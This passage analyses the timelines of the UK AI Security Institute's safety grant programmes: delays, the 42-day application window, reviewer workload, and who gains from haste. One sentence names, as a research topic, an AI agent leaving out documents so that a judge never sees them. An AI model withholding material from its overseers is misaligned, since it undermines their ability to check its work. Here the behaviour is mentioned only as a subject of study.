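If the length of those tasks doubles every six months, it would have grown about fivefold between the November 2024 proposal deadline and the end of a project in February 2026. If AISI had decided instantly and the team had started the next day, the length would still have grown fourfold by the end of the 12-month project. A faster decision helps, but most of the change happens while the researchers are working. For studies that test particular models, being able to switch to newer ones halfway through probably matters more. The Leeds team ran its first experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was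 old before the grants began, so a quicker competition wouldn't have made those results more current.

Other research goes out of date more slowly because it studies problems that can occur with any model. Two layers of protection at a refinery can fail together if both depend on the same model, and an AI agent can leave out documents that a judge then never sees. A few months' delay does little damage to such research unless hospitals or courts are about to buy the systems and would have acted on the findings.

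The delays mattered more for the programme as a whole, because AISI planned to use the results of phase one to guide the larger projects in phase two. AISI wrote in *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, published as applications opened in October 2024, that it wanted to be ready for much wider use of AI within two to five years. The first projects ended almost 16 months later, so two-thirds of the shorter period had gone before AISI would have had their final results. Even if AISI had opened phase two the next day and run it as fast as phase one, the larger projects would not have started until the end of May 2026, and a two-year project would have finished in 2028. Starting a few of the larger projects early, on subjects that clearly needed them, would have saved far more time than any change to the review.

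### Who pays for haste?

Short deadlines favour existing teams. Applicants had 42 days to find partners, write a proposal and get their organisation's approval. Someone who had signed up for updates in May could have spent the summer putting a team together, while someone who first heard of the scheme in late October had about a month. Teams that already employed the researchers they needed also had an advantage after the decision. The University of Cambridge team, for example, was adding to a project on AI in the public sector that it had already begun with other funding, though it still had to advertise for another researcher.

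Over 300 teams applied in those six weeks. Most of the winners came from outside AI safety, but they had research experience and many had large departments to support them, so the rush did less damage than it might have. A small charity with no grants office would have found it much harder to produce a detailed budget over Christmas. This may be one reason why no small charity leads any of the 20 projects, although AISI hasn't published how many small charities applied.

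Moving quickly can also weaken the review, but only if reviewers spend less time reading. Each of the 150 volunteers who reviewed applications for the Systemic AI Safety Grants had three hours of work, so they could finish in the single week UKRI gave them. Most of the time in a typical competition goes on finding reviewers, chasing them and waiting for the panel's next meeting, all of which a funder can cut without making a worse decision.

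The Alignment Project's timetable was closer to the limit of what was feasible. AISI planned to tell applicants one week after the deadline whether they were shortlisted. The main parts of the form came to at most 1,200 words, and AISI assessed each application on five criteria. At 15 minutes per application, or three minutes per criterion, 800 applications would take 200 hours, which six people could just about manage in a week. Having a second person review each application would double the hours. AISI may well have taken longer once it saw how many people had applied, and that would have been the right decision.

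The easiest delay to shorten was the one before the systemic grants opened, when there were no applications to review. If AISI had had its rules and partners ready when Donelan spoke in Seoul, the election would still have delayed the launch until July, but a new minister could then have approved it within a few weeks and opened applications in August, two months earlier than they did open. Applicants could also have had an extra month to write them.
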